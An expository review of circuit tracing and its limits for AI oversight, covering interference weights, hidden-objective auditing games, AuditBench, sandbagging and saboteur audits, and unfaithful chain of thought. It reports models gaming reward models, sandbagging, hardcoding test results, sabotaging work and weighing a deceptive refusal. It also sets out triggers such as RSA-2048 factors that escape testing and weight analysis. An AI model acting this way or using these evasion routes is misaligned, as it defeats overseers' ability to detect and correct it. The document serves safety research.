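Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more systematic search, which would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive features come on. On a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, that would take about 4,700 runs of the model, which is feasible. But the search would miss the "can't answer" feature in the example above, because removing one of the two suppressing features raises the total only from −2 to 0.5, still below the threshold. Researchers would have to remove features in pairs or larger groups, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

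### Features narrower than the concept

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They expected a "say 'during'" feature to be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them, perhaps because it represented one kind of context in which "during" tends to come next.

Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A reader who relied on its label would wrongly assume that it responds to those two as well.

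Training a transcoder with more features is the most obvious way to reduce error nodes, but larger transcoders made the "during" features even narrower. A smaller transcoder would give more general features but account for less of the model's computation.

Narrow features may also hide how a computation is organised. In the joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a spiral, or helix, in the space of their internal activity, and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but only the helix shows how the entries are related. The training losses reward the transcoder for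 preserving information but not geometric structure.

Even for addition, where researchers can check their labels against every possible problem, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes. They had trouble separating features that track a number's approximate size at different scales. They expect it to be much harder to distinguish dozens of slightly different features for refusing requests, and suspect that labels such as "harmful request" lump together features that play different roles. An overseer would need those distinctions to know exactly when a model will refuse.

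Grouping narrow features into supernodes works around the problem, but even an automated version such as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* starts from a finished graph and cannot restore anything the features failed to capture. Ameisen and colleagues think a lasting solution will need features at several levels of generality at once. They suggest that Matryoshka autoencoders, or methods that combine related features after training, might help. With either, a graph could show a single "say 'during'" node that the reader could expand to see the specific contexts it covers.

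## What does an explanation of one prompt show about other prompts?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a different prompt would produce different edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that the same mechanisms operate in other contexts but cannot guarantee it.

One of their cases shows how much a graph can change even between translations of the same sentence. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When the researchers replaced the features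 for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. So this step carries over, but showing that for three prompts took three graphs and a set of experiments.

### Weights that stay fixed

One part of each edge does not depend on the prompt. A feature can influence a later one through the residual stream at the same position, through attention heads, or through other features in between. Along the residual stream, its contribution is its activity multiplied by a number that training has fixed, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight:

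$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

This is the edge weight from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, excluding paths through attention. Calculating it for every pair of features would give a wiring diagram of the replacement model that applies to all inputs.

Some connections in this diagram make sense. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for adding 6 and 9 and for adding 7 and 8. Features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, which no graph of a single request could show. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections hard to understand.

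One reason is that virtual weights leave out everything that attention carries between words. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for each attention head, but they would also need to know which words that head attends to and when, and they would still miss effects that pass through several heads in a row.

### Interference

Superposition is also a problem because millions of features share the residual stream, which gives almost every feature some connection to every later one, even if the two are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call these meaningless connections interference.

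Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show where such connections come from, using the small networks that demonstrated superposition. One of these networks stored five features as a pentagon. It only had to copy each feature, so the ideal circuit has five weights, one from each feature to itself. The actual network has 25, because each feature is also connected to the other four. The extra weights exist only because five features had to fit into two dimensions, and they make the network's output worse or at best don't help.

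In 18L, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some connected it to related features, such as another for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. They treat this as suggestive, since the sample could have missed the rare texts on which those connections matter.

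### Correcting for features that never meet

The correction is to multiply each virtual weight by a number that reflects how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activity, weighted by the target's activity on each token. Suppose the target is active on only two tokens, at strengths 1 and 3, and the source's activity on them is 0 and 4. The fraction is $(1 \times 0 + 3 \times 4)/(1 + 3) = 3$, so a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 1.5. If two features are never active together, the fraction is 0, so the connection disappears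 regardless of its virtual weight.

When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, both sensible ones stayed near the top, most unrelated ones dropped out, and many more of the rest were interpretable. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top because their features are often active together, so TWERA does more than remove noise from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA depends on the texts researchers use to measure co-activation, which makes it a less reliable description of the weights.

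TWERA also captures very little inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress the "can't answer" features. Suppose one of these connections has a virtual weight of −5 and always switches its target off. The two features are then never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a value of 0, as it would for two unrelated features. If the suppression occasionally fails, only the failures contribute to the value. An overseer using TWERA to find what can switch off a model's refusals would therefore miss these connections.

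### One sum

Another way to avoid interference is to study a small set of related prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition and produced the most complete account so far of a computation that holds across many inputs. They began with a graph for a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=", on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The graph has parallel paths, one of which computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature, which is active when the model adds two such numbers, and this feeds features for sums ending in 5. Another path computes the rough size. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". A third path has intermediate precision. The rough size and the last digit together give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

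The lookup features are a step that the transcoder cannot skip. A feature's preactivation is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature received the two numbers separately, its preactivations would satisfy

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold for both sums on the left. It would then also exceed it for at least one sum on the right, where the answer is 4 or 6. The model therefore has to combine the two numbers in an intermediate step before any feature can respond to their sum alone.

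The researchers could disrupt the last-digit path and leave the estimate of size mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last digit. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt and no sign of the school method, so an overseer could not have learned the general rule by asking the model.

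### All 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues went beyond a single sum by running all 10,000 addition prompts with both numbers between 0 and 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid, where a feature for one sum appears as a diagonal line and a feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. Within this set, the plot shows a feature's behaviour completely, so nobody has to guess its meaning from a sample of texts.

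The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least ten of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of these connections were interpretable without correcting for co-activation, and they formed a general version of the first graph, in which features for a particular number feed lookup features, which feed features for properties of the sum. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers. The researchers describe the result as a collection of rules of thumb that build on one another, rather than a step-by-step procedure.

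The plots also show how much a wrong label matters. One label described the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as responding to any sum ending in 5. Of the 10,000 prompts, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, but only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly expect the feature to be active on the other 800. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in their texts. A single graph would not reveal either kind of mistake, because both concern other prompts.

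The helix account of addition is more unified than the transcoder account. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also plays a part in subtraction, multiplication and integer division in three mid-sized models. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method, although some features, such as those for sums beginning with 95, do not fit it. If both accounts are right, the transcoder's rules cover every two-digit sum but leave out the principle that would extend them to other operations.

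### The same feature in other places

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many texts that do not look like addition. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. They also found it active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

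This is strong evidence that a component from one graph can do the same job elsewhere. It does not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add, and the researchers leave both to future work. The same step can also have different effects in different prompts, so knowing what a feature computes is not enough to know what the model will do with the result. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would for a simple sum, but features for the type of expression also help the model use the 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27.

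Addition is also unusually easy to study because researchers can list every problem in advance, which nobody can do for the requests a model ought to refuse. Ameisen and colleagues say circuit research should aim for "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and that their own work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

### How far can testing fill the gap?

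An overseer without a general explanation could still test the model many times and see whether it ever misbehaves. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a simple model to work out what a clean record is worth. Suppose the model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$ on every trial, the trials are independent, and before testing the overseer considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $m$ acceptable trials, her probability density for $p$ is $(m+1)p^m$, because a clean record is more likely when $p$ is close to 1. The chance that the next $n$ trials are all acceptable is then

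$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^m\,p^n\,dp = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

so the chance of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After 10,000 clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is $1{,}000{,}000/1{,}010{,}001$, or about 99%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 99 million clean trials. Testing a product about a hundred times as much as it is used is impractical when millions of people use it.

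The 99% depends strongly on the starting assumption, which the post calls conservative. If the overseer instead starts with a 90% belief that the model never misbehaves and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the values of $p$, then after the same 10,000 clean trials the chance of a failure in a million uses falls to about 1 in 90,000. The tests are identical, so the difference comes entirely from her reasons for thinking that the model might never fail. An explanation of the model that holds across prompts could supply such reasons, while a clean record does little to help her choose between the two starting assumptions.

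The post also considers a model that is disposed to misbehave but cannot distinguish testing from use, and so misbehaves at random. If its rate of misbehavior were set to maximize its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving in use, its chance of misbehaving at least once in use would be $n/(m+n)$, almost the same as before. With 10,000 tests and a million uses, that rate is about one in 217,000. The model would pass every test about 95% of the time, and its chance of misbehaving at least once in use would be 99%.

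### A condition nobody can produce

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. A deceptive model could look for a sign that testing is over. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that the company RSA published as a challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could misbehave only when its input contains those primes. It can check for them with one multiplication, but no tester can write such an input. Someone may well publish the primes one day, and the model would then begin to misbehave.

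This model would pass every test, however many the overseer ran, so she would learn nothing about it from a clean record. The formula fails because the probability of acceptable behaviour differs between testing and use. A model trained on web text could use a more ordinary trigger, such as the date, which is always later in use than in training. To make the formula valid again, developers would have to remove every detectable difference between training and use, while the model searched for one they had missed.

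Circuit tracing has the same limitation as testing in this case, because an attribution graph is made from a prompt and nobody can write the prompt that makes the model misbehave. The features involved would be inactive on any other prompt, so a graph of that prompt would leave them out. To find the mechanism before the model misbehaves, the overseer would have to read it from the weights.

### Reading circuits from the weights

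Olah and colleagues suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to such a reading, and say that avoiding it was their primary reason for studying attribution graphs. They propose counting a weight as part of a real circuit if removing it makes the model worse at predicting text, as measured by the loss, and as interference otherwise. Testing every weight this way is infeasible for a large model, because 30 million features form up to 450 trillion pairs.

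*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the idea to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewriting it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make the model's predictions worse, but other parts of the model outweigh it here.

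The researchers then removed weights, starting with those that had the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But even after the 85% cut, about 50 million of the 331 million weights remained, far more than the original model had. The researchers also estimated that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%. They conclude that reading global circuits requires both identifying interference and finding a better set of units than tokens and transcoder features.

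Developers could also train for sparse connections. Turner and colleagues describe transformers in which most weights are zero, and cross-layer transcoders in which each feature depends on only a few earlier features. Sparse transformers have simpler circuits but lose some capability, and there is evidence that the circuits extracted from them can be unfaithful.

It is unclear whether an overseer could safely ignore interference. Olah and colleagues think she quite likely could when the question is what a model is trying to do, because training did not favour those weights for any purpose. They add that this claim needs serious scrutiny, and that whether global analysis is possible may depend on it. An interference weight still affects the model when an unusual input activates both of the features it connects, and one hypothesis is that such weights help cause adversarial examples, which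 are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

A deliberate trigger raises the opposite problem, because the filters could discard a real circuit as interference. Suppose a model has a feature for the factors of RSA-2048 that connects strongly to features for sabotage. Because the factors never appear in the text researchers use for their measurements, they never activate these features together, and removing the connection doesn't change the loss. TWERA and the loss test would both discard the connection, and a transcoder trained on the same text probably wouldn't have a feature for the factors.

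## Can partial explanations catch a model with a hidden goal?

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a goal, trained it not to admit to that goal, and asked teams of other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The teams' task was close to an overseer's. Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs of the same model that year, but they already knew about the goal, so their graphs show what a hidden goal looks like to someone who knows where to look.

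### A model that plays to its grader

The goal concerns reward models, which developers use to score a chat model's answers during training. A reward model can be biased, giving high scores to answers with features people don't want. The researchers invented a set of such biases and described them in fictional documents, many of which mention a study at the University of Oxford. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that include chocolate, poems followed by a verse about the poem, and answers that encourage people to vote whenever politics comes up.

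The model first learned from the documents. The researchers then trained it to act on most of the biases, penalised it for mentioning them, and held the rest back as a test. For example, they never directly trained the model to add verses about its own poems, yet it did so more often as the other training went on. Separate habits would probably not have spread this way, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

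Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study and its biases, but it was also active on all 100 short conversations they tried. When they gave the model the same 100 messages without the conversation format, the feature was active on just one, a request for a poem. Five more features related to the biases were active on between 19% and 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the unformatted messages.

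These features also appeared in graphs for the model's biased answers, and suppressing them made those answers much rarer.

| Request | What the model adds | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Advice to call 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| A list of top law schools | Encouragement to vote | 56% | 0% |

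A third graph was less clear. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for herbs and other recipe contexts contributed more, apparently because training had also given the model a habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who saw only this graph might have noticed the habit without discovering the hidden goal.

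The researchers had help that an auditor would lack. They knew the goal and which requests would bring it out, and they had trained the transcoder on the documents that described it, so a feature for the biases was likely to exist. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the method could find subtler goals that no document in the training data spells out.

The researchers were surprised to find that the bias features were active in every conversation, whatever its subject. They suggest that auditors could look for features tied to the conversation format itself, since these may reveal a model's most ingrained characteristics. Auditors could do this without guessing the model's goal. But the search works here only because this model's goal was always active. A goal that influences a model only after a rare cue would leave no such trace in ordinary conversations.

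### Auditors who did not know the goal

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a known problem and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a model built by Marks and colleagues. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the game with the same model.

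Language models can attempt the challenge as often as researchers like, because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that was given the same challenge in July 2025, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internals. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

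Pooling helped less than it seems. If runs were independent and the combining process always recognised a correct answer, four runs that each had a 13% chance of success would together succeed about 43% of the time ($1 - 0.87^4$). With many agents, the success rate should have been far higher. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or the process that combined their findings sometimes overlooked the correct one.

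Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a partial view of a model's internals can help an auditor find a goal she doesn't know. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on a new model. The search could also find documents describing the biases in the training data, and a goal that emerged by accident would come with no such documents.

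In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flawed model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. After the last stage of training, attempts to get the model to confess almost never worked. Neither did two methods that had sometimes exposed the original model. Having the original model write the user's next message had revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%.

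They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary version of Llama, without the fictional documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one was active wherever the model acted on a bias, for example when it recommended a film or wrote a whole number with a needless decimal place. It was also active on the fictional documents. Training the model to conceal its goal had changed what it said but had not stopped this feature from being active.

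The researchers say they cannot tell whether finding this feature would have led an auditing team to the hidden goal. They recognised the connection because they already knew the biases. In the ordinary model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, with some activity on text about machine learning, so its usual label would have given little indication of a hidden goal.

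### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every answer, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects. The researchers planted each behaviour by training either on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them evasive answers or by also penalising answers that gave the behaviour away. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models.

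The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
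| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do use the internals helped only on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession. When that training also penalised revealing answers, agents with these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

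Internal tools helped the agent investigate models that argue against regulating AI whenever specific legislation comes up. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder. Features for regulation and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with either of two prompting tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but with one prompting tool it succeeded almost every time.

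The agent was also part of the problem. On a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same features.

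The agent had feature labels but no attribution graphs to show how features connect, so the benchmark does not test circuit tracing directly. Graphs might have helped in the programming case by showing that features for test formats contributed to the answer itself, but they would also have given the agent much more to read.

### Sandbagging and sabotage

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. A "red team" built models with abilities locked behind a password, and a "blue team" had to pick them out. In a trial with five simple models, two of them sandbagging, the blue team caught all but one by reading transcripts and prompting. In the final game, which used more difficult models, these methods missed sandbagging and wrongly flagged many normal models. Methods that used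 the models' internals did better but remained vulnerable.

In *AuditBench*, the agent looks for behaviour that will appear if it asks the right question. In the sandbagging study, a wrong answer to a hard question looks the same whether the model can't do better or is deliberately underperforming, so information from inside the model is more useful.

Anthropic carried out what it calls an alignment audit before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and says its automated agents helped. The behaviours that Anthropic links to the published assessment came from an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Another agent, which had interpretability tools, also found some notable behaviours. Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report cited audits of later models as evidence that Claude models were unlikely to sabotage the company.

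Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how reliable such audits are. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working on Anthropic's own projects. Two other models were harmless. A testing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

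The auditor identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. The agent alone would have flagged only one of the three saboteurs, in both its summary and its average scores. Its assessments of individual transcripts were almost always right, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

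This audit relied on behaviour and on what the models wrote, so we can't tell from it how much interpretability would have added. It was also an easy test in one respect, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them, while considering an unauthorised request to release a model, wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, wondered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might build trust. It then refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. The auditor could see the motive because the model had written down its reasons, which raises the question of how far such reasoning can be trusted.

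### When the written reasoning is not the real reasoning

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare these steps with the computation behind them. In the clearest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem was a variant of one on which the model had claimed to use a calculator.

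In the graph, features for the "4" in the user's hint and the "5" by which the model was about to multiply activated a feature for dividing 4 by 5. This led to a feature for outputting 8, and the model wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the chain of thought changed to reach the new number. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, the model found the correct root whatever the hint.

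An overseer reading the text would have seen a plausible intermediate step. The graph showed where the step came from, and the test with different hints confirmed it. But someone who already suspects that the model is following the hint can show it by changing the hint, without a graph. The graph could help by raising that suspicion, but here the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. They say their experiments do not simulate an audit in which nobody has a strong expectation. The graph also doesn't show why the model paid attention to the hint, because circuit tracing does not explain attention patterns.

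Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. Making an attribution graph for every token of a long chain of thought takes too much computation, so their method picks a few tokens in each sentence, giving priority to those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It makes one small graph per sentence, and a neural network compresses each graph into a vector. The method also makes a second set of vectors from the model's ordinary internal activity as it processes each sentence.

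Each set of vectors forms a network of linked sentences. The method measures how much the two networks differ in the content of their sentences and in how the sentences connect, and flags the reasoning as unfaithful if the difference exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained it on examples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful.

| Set of questions | Graph-based detector | Best other method | Language model as judge |
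|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% | 70.2% |

The figures are the share of chains of thought that each method classified correctly. The detector led on all four sets, by 3.3 to 11.5 percentage points. The paper's text gives the detector's lead on mathematics as 5.4 points, which does not match the paper's results, and a second table appears to swap the mathematics and biology scores. On the misconception questions, the accuracies of the methods that do not use circuits all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 90, but those of the two circuit-based methods do not. The researchers may have scored the two groups of methods on different samples or averaged several runs, so the gaps are uncertain, especially the smaller ones.

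An accuracy of 78% means that the detector misjudges more than one chain of thought in five. It also learned to agree with human annotators, who applied fixed criteria and could not observe the model's internal process directly. If a model wrote reasoning that fooled the annotators, the training data would label it as faithful, and the detector would learn to accept it. Overseers most need to catch this kind of example. When trained on one set and tested on another, the detector often kept most of its performance, but in most cases involving mathematics it fell to less than half that of a detector trained and tested on the same set.

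The detector treats each graph as a fingerprint, and no person reads it. Such fingerprints also carry information about other failures. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions using retrieved documents. It compares graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, fewer isolated parts and less concentration on a single node. These differences do not show which step went wrong, but a statistic that separates correct answers from incorrect ones can be useful even when most of a graph is unreadable.

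### Can a partial view support a claim about the whole?

The case against relying on partial explanations, which draws mainly on Hubinger's work, has three premises:

1. To call a model safe is to claim that nothing in it would produce unacceptable behaviour on any input it will meet.
2. A partial method examines some of the model's computation on some inputs.
3. The part that it did not examine could contain something that produces such behaviour.

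A clean result from a partial method cannot establish that a model is safe. The researchers who developed circuit tracing accept this, and they consider the gaps in their understanding unacceptably large for anyone who wants to guarantee that a powerful AI system is under control.

The audits give a rough idea of how much a clean result should lower an overseer's suspicion. Suppose an overseer again starts with a 10% suspicion, this time of a hidden behaviour, and her auditing agent finds nothing. If the agent performs as well as the best combination in *AuditBench*, which succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls to about 1.5%. If it only matches the average success rate on the hardest models, 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%. She does not know which kind of model she has. Both figures also assume that the agent never raises a false alarm. *AuditBench*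 cannot test this, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent had to make ten guesses on each.

Supporters of partial tools reply that the argument sets a standard that no current method meets, including testing. If developers will release models anyway, a tool that catches some hidden goals is better than none. Auditors also don't need a complete account of a model to find a hidden goal, since one well-tested example of sabotage is enough to stop a release. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor had examined only a small part of what the saboteur models could do when he wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

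Partial tools help most if they catch what other methods miss. Suppose tests of behaviour miss half of all hidden goals, and so does inspection of a model's internals. Together they miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but still half if they fail on the same models. *AuditBench* suggests that the failures overlap, because internal tools helped most on models that were already easier to audit and did not help on the hardest ones. The sandbagging study suggests less overlap, as does the replication of the hidden-goal model, in which a feature still tracked the biases after the model had stopped confessing.

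Lindsey and colleagues also argue that circuit tracing can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simpler tools can often test for a mechanism once an auditor suspects it, but the researchers expect that thinking of the right mechanism will get harder as models become more capable. The failures in *AuditBench* support the claim that finding the right hypothesis is hard, since agents often had the evidence but did not come up with the right explanation. The failures don't yet support the claim that circuit tracing would help, because in the programming case the internal tool supplied a good clue and the agent did not use it.

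Hubinger's best answer is that the planted models are unrepresentative. Researchers trained them to refuse to confess, but not to evade internal tools, and there is no evidence that the models tried to evade those tools on their own. A model that understood how people inspect it might keep its goal out of the features they look at. A related objection is that any tool that makes a model readable has to leave things out, so an overseer who relies on the summary can miss a deception that she would have recognised if she had seen it. For example, if a model behaves badly only at night, a tool might drop its check for darkness because the check looks like an ordinary adjustment for lighting. Pruning an attribution graph involves the same kind of choice about what to leave out.

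Some sceptics conclude that it would be better to train a detector directly on whole models, without relying on a summary. But training examples are hard to find, because the detector has to learn from models already known to be deceptive, and nobody can be sure that it would recognise a model that deceives in a new way. Shen and colleagues' detector, which learned from human labels, had a smaller version of this problem when it transferred badly to mathematics.

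Hubinger still sees a use for partial tools. He thinks overseers will fail if they must judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive, so he would use transparency tools during training to detect the conditions that make deception possible, before the model has any reason to hide them. One such condition is that the model begins to pursue consequences beyond its immediate task. The tools would then need to detect only one early change. One critic has replied that judging a finished model is hopeless only if the model is much more intelligent than its overseer.

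The auditing games do not test Hubinger's proposal, because the auditors received finished models. This made the games harder than the situation he recommends, though they were easier in that the models were not trying to evade the auditors' tools. To test his proposal, inspectors would have to examine models repeatedly during training, without being told whether or when a hidden goal was developing. Giving the inspectors attribution graphs in only some runs would also show how much circuit tracing adds to auditors' existing methods.
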